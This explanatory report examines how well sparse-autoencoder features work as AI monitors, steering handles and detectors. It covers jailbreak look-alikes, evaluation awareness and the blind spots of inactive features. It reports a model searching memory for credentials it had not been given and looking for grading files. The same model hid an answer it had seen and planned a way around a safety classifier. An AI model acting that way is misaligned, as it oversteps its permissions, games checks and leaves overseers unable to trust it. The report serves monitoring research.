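| Low | 95% | 20% | 95 | 1,980 | 5% |
| Medium | 70% | 2% | 70 | 198 | 26% |
| High | 40% | 0.1% | 40 | 10 | 80% |

If a missed error is m times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm is 5m + 1,980 at the low threshold, 30m + 198 at the middle one and 60m + 10 at the high one. The high threshold does the least harm when m is below about 6, and the low one when m is above about 71. A false alarm does much more harm if it shuts down an AI than if it sends code to a reviewer, so m is smaller for shutdowns and the threshold should be higher. Readers can't choose the threshold that suits their use if a report gives only one.

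### How SAE-based monitors have performed

In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether SAE latents can detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained detectors on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources.

The prompts included look-alikes of both kinds. Some were harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak, wording meant to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Others contained harmful text but asked for something innocuous, such as a word count. The test set used jailbreaks and innocuous requests that weren't in the training set.

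A linear probe on the model's activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on new ones. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Single latents from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) did much worse, though the best one came close in some cases after the researchers trained the SAE further on chat data. Probes that combined about 20 latents did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar prompts, but their performance dropped more on new ones. Smith and colleagues had expected a smaller drop, because they thought a probe with few latents would be less able to learn accidental cues.

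Part of the problem is that the SAE loses relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, performance fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones. They also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that latents for accidental cues may be as easy for a probe to pick up as latents for the real signal. Their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

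The linear probe's result is impressive, but a probe with an AUROC near 1 can still raise many false alarms. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow normal distributions with equal spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.999 can catch 90% of harmful prompts while flagging 0.1% of harmless ones. The first example used these rates, and 8% of its alarms were correct.

Smith and colleagues describe their look-alikes in detail, which most studies don't do. But their scores combine all the test prompts, so someone building a monitor can't tell whether the weaker detectors missed disguised requests or reacted to innocuous ones. The paper also gives no description of the best latents to compare with these failures.

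The latents did help the researchers find a flaw in the data. One latent that seemed to respond to question marks was among the best at separating the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed such differences before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could detect accidental cues about as well as SAEs.

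On real text, some of the performance gap between latents and probes could come from wrong labels. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) rules this out for artificial data, where the researchers know exactly when each feature is present. The best type of SAE had an F1 score of about 0.88, while linear probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The probes should do better because, unlike the SAE, they were trained on the correct labels. A latent is most useful as a detector when nobody has labelled examples to train a probe.

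### A monitor in commercial use

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes an SAE-based monitor that Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, uses to find names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to its AI agents. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message, and an SAE with 32,768 latents encodes the model's activations. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then classifies each token. To protect users' privacy, Goodfire trained the classifier only on synthetic messages, but tested it on both synthetic and real ones.

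The SAE classifier had an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire asked the same Llama model to find the personal data. It also lost less performance on real messages than probes on the raw activations. That result conflicts with DeepMind's, and Goodfire suggests several reasons. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger, the SAE had fewer latents for its model's size, the task was to classify tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the text was Japanese. In a separate comparison on English data alone, the SAE classifier did not beat the probe on raw activations.

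Goodfire fine-tuned a smaller language model for the task. It did as well as the SAE classifier at finding the exact boundaries of personal data, and better when a partial match was enough. Goodfire argues that SAE classifiers are still convenient because a company can add new ones to the same small model at little extra cost.

An F1 score of 96% means precision and recall are both at least 92%. But precision depends on how common personal data is in the test messages, and Goodfire doesn't report a separate false-alarm rate. It also doesn't list confusable strings, such as order numbers that look like phone numbers. The company says the latents the classifier uses are very interpretable, but it hasn't published their descriptions. The results are good evidence that latents can be useful classifier inputs, but very little evidence that someone could build a monitor from one latent and its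 label.

### Steering needs a curve

Someone who wants to steer a model needs to know how changing a feature affects its output, and this can be hard to guess from the feature's description. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, includes an example. In one session, an early version of the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given. Anthropic reran the session while steering with a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code".

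Lowering the feature made the model search for credentials less, and it did the task by ordinary means. Raising it moderately also reduced the search, because the model more often stopped and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad behaviour more common and a larger one made it less common. Anthropic proposes that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it, and that the judgement has the stronger effect at high values. This is plausible, but the steering results alone don't establish it.

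This field of the report should show the effect of strengthening the feature by several amounts, including small ones, along with the rate of refusals and nonsensical answers. A reader who saw only the result of one large increase might conclude that strengthening this feature always makes the model safer. The field should also name the model version, because Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

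The right steering strength can also depend on the length of the conversation. In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), researchers tuned the strength by trial and error and had to lower it in conversations with several turns to avoid damaging the model's output. A strength that works on single prompts may therefore be too high for a chatbot.

The effect of suppressing a feature also depends on how much of the relevant information the SAE captures. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) studies the use of SAEs to stop models from revealing patients' names, ID numbers, phone numbers and emails. It measures the SAE's reconstruction error separately at the tokens that contain personal data, because a low average error over all tokens can hide large errors at these. The error at these tokens was higher in the deep layers of two of the models.

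The usual ablation procedure adds the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error back, so if part of a phone number's representation is in that error, setting every relevant latent to zero leaves that part in the model. An edit can also make the model less likely to output the number after one prompt without removing the number, so the tester should try to recover it with other prompts before reporting that the model can no longer reveal it.

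### Reading a label inside a circuit

A circuit is a set of connected features that together produce some part of a model's output. Analysts usually study a circuit on one prompt, where each feature has a particular activation. They need a report to give the precision at that activation, not just the average or the figure for the strongest examples.

One reply to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the example of an analyst who finds that a later feature combines the Golden Gate Bridge feature with a feature for positive sentiment. The analyst understands the later feature when the bridge feature is strongly active, but not when the bridge feature is weakly active, because its label doesn't explain the weak activations.

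The more features a circuit contains, the less likely it is that all their labels are right. If each of five labels has a 90% chance of being right at the observed activation, and the errors are independent, all five are right 59% of the time. At 60% each, all five are right only 8% of the time. One remedy suggested in the critique is to hide all activations below about half of the maximum. This would make the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it could remove features that the circuit needs, since weak activations still contribute to the output.

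An analyst can avoid relying on a wrong label by testing it on the prompt they are studying. A few edits to that prompt can show what activates the feature there, even when the general description is wrong. The analyst should start with the features that have the largest effect on the output, which often aren't the most active ones.

### What an inactive feature rules out

An auditor who looks for signs of deception may find that the "deception" feature is inactive throughout a transcript. How reassuring this is depends mostly on the feature's sensitivity. If the auditor first thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is being deceptive, and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the chance after finding the feature inactive is:

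| Sensitivity | Chance of deception when the feature is inactive |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| Not measured | Unknown |

An accurate description can't replace this measurement, because some accurately described features stay inactive on most of the texts that should activate them. Checking several features helps only if they miss different cases. If three deception features all fail to activate on Serbian text, finding all three inactive on a Serbian transcript is no more reassuring than finding one inactive.

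The dictionary may also have no feature for the concept. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* compared 22 safety-related features from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary of 1 million latents with those published from the dictionary of 34 million, and found a related feature for only seven. A commenter pointed out that the published lists probably weren't complete, so the true number may be higher. Another noted that weak activations of several other features could represent deception, and then no single feature would reveal it. Small changes to the input can also alter SAE readings, so an inactive feature is weaker evidence that the concept is absent when someone has a reason to avoid detection.

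Users can rely on features more safely as a source of leads. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially good for discovering unknown ones. An auditor who reads the transcripts where a feature is active can find behaviour that nobody thought to test, and a false alarm wastes only some reading time.

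### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Safety tests are less informative if the model behaves well because it recognises a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often said it thought it was being tested, so Anthropic looked for features responsible for this. Over the course of training, four SAE features had become more active on tests of misbehaviour. Their labels were "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". Anthropic added six more SAE features and four directions that it made by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another.

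The researchers steered the model away from each of these 14 directions on 100 prompts that gave it an opportunity to misbehave. Without steering, the model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Steering away from any of them made it mention this less often. For some directions, it also misbehaved in up to 8–9% of cases, though most results were zero or between 1% and 5%. Steering away from ten random features never led to misbehaviour.

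The typical effect is smaller than 8–9%, because that is the best of 14 results and the researchers tuned the strength to get large effects. A result of 1% is just one prompt. But the random features make it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. The effect was weaker on a test of research sabotage and absent on a test about financial crimes.

These results concern what happens when researchers change the features. An auditor might simply want to read a feature's activation and infer whether the model thinks it is in a test. Anthropic tried a version of this on 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot of the model. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the activations of the four features predicted misbehaviour only weakly, though better than chance.

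Judging by its label, a feature for fake or suspicious content should also activate on a real phishing email, which is not a test. In the parts of the card on steering and prediction, Anthropic gives the features' labels but not their sensitivity, inactive cases or confusable inputs. To use one of these features to detect evaluation awareness, an auditor would need at least its activations on suspicious content from real use and on realistic tests that contain nothing suspicious.

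### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview during training

In 2026, features became a more regular part of these assessments. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) lists SAE features among the practical tools for investigating that model's behaviour. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used SAE features to search transcripts from training.

An automated pipeline used pairs of contrasting examples to find features for concepts such as deception, evaluation awareness, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring). Anthropic recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript and flagged transcripts where it exceeded the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The pipeline removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction involving it, and people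 reviewed the most concerning groups that remained.

With this threshold, each feature flags about 1% of transcripts like those in the calibration set, even if nothing is wrong. If the behaviour occurs in 1 of 10,000 transcripts and the feature catches 90% of cases, fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. With 50 independent features, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would get at least one flag. The later filtering is therefore essential. Because the flag uses a maximum, the calibration set also needs transcripts similar in length to those being checked.

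The monitoring did find behaviour worth knowing about. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files with the grading criteria for its task. In another transcript, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Anthropic took this to mean that the model represented the workaround as morally wrong. This could be tested with a minimal pair in which the user asks the model to empty the files. If the feature is equally active then, it may be responding to the loss of data rather than to wrongdoing.

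Anthropic makes an important disclosure by naming two kinds of confusable input, reading and fiction. But its account of the monitoring omits how many transcripts the filters removed and how often the features miss the behaviour. The successful examples can't fill this gap because they are in the sample only if a feature was active, so they would look the same whether the features caught 90% of such cases or 10%.

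Sensitivity matters most in a case where Anthropic drew a conclusion from inactive features. A model had been told not to read certain database records, but its search was too broad and returned the answer to its task. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, and Anthropic took this as a sign that what happened was "genuinely accidental". Features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared, and the model then hid what it had seen.

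The later activations make the inference somewhat stronger, because they show that the features can activate in this kind of transcript. But by then the answer was in the text, and a feature that responds to a visible answer may not respond to a plan to look for one. A better check would use transcripts, selected without using the features, in which the model says it is about to break such a rule by searching for an answer. If the features are active before nearly all of those searches, their inactivity here is good evidence of an accident.

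An active feature can be ambiguous too. In another session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned a way around it. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active, but a separate tool that turns activations into text indicated that the model considered its plan legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features reflected the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. Anthropic warns that the tool can invent details, so neither the features nor the tool's output establishes what the model intended.

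### Features of biological models

Some language models train on DNA instead of text. A scientist can't look at the strongest examples of such a model's features and see what they share, because the examples are long strings of A, C, G and T. One solution is to start from a known biological concept and look for features that match it. Mukherjee, in a blog post about the DNA model Evo 2, explains how its developers did this for coding regions, the parts of DNA that contain instructions for proteins:

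1. Run a stretch of DNA, for example 100,000 bases, through the model and an SAE with 32,768 latents.
2. Average each latent's activation over the coding bases, and separately over the non-coding ones.
3. Subtract the second average from the first, and keep the ten or so latents with the largest differences.

The subtraction removes features that are active everywhere in the sample. If the DNA comes from a bacterium, a latent for bacterial DNA might average 5.0 in coding regions and 4.9 elsewhere, while a latent for coding regions averages 2.0 and 0.1. Ranking by the coding average alone would put the bacterial latent first. Ranking by the difference puts the coding latent first, with 1.9 against 0.1 for the bacterial latent.

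However, the subtraction doesn't remove latents that respond to other differences between coding and non-coding regions. Coding DNA usually has a higher share of the bases G and C, so a latent that responds only to this share could also rank highly. The scientist therefore needs the report to include look-alike sequences, such as non-coding DNA from the same organism with the same share of G and C as the coding DNA. Old copies of genes that no longer produce a working protein would be an even harder test.

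The genetic code also allows a good minimal pair. The cell reads coding DNA in groups of three bases, so inserting one base changes every later group, while inserting three leaves the later groups intact. If a latent becomes inactive after one extra base but stays active after three, it depends on the grouping and not just on the mix of bases. If neither insertion changes its activity, the latent may be responding to a simpler statistical cue.

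Mukherjee notes that the developers also checked their features with F1 scores, but a score from one genome may not hold in another. Most bacterial DNA is coding, compared with about 1% of human DNA. A latent for coding DNA with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would have a precision of 99% in a genome that is 90% coding, but only 15% in one that is 1% coding.

If the latent is active in a region of DNA that the database lists as non-coding, the activation may be a false alarm, or the database may be missing a gene. The report's results on confusable sequences help scientists decide which of these activations to follow up in the laboratory. An activation in an unlisted region is a much better candidate for a new gene if the report shows that the latent stays inactive on non-coding DNA with a similar mix of bases and on old, broken genes.
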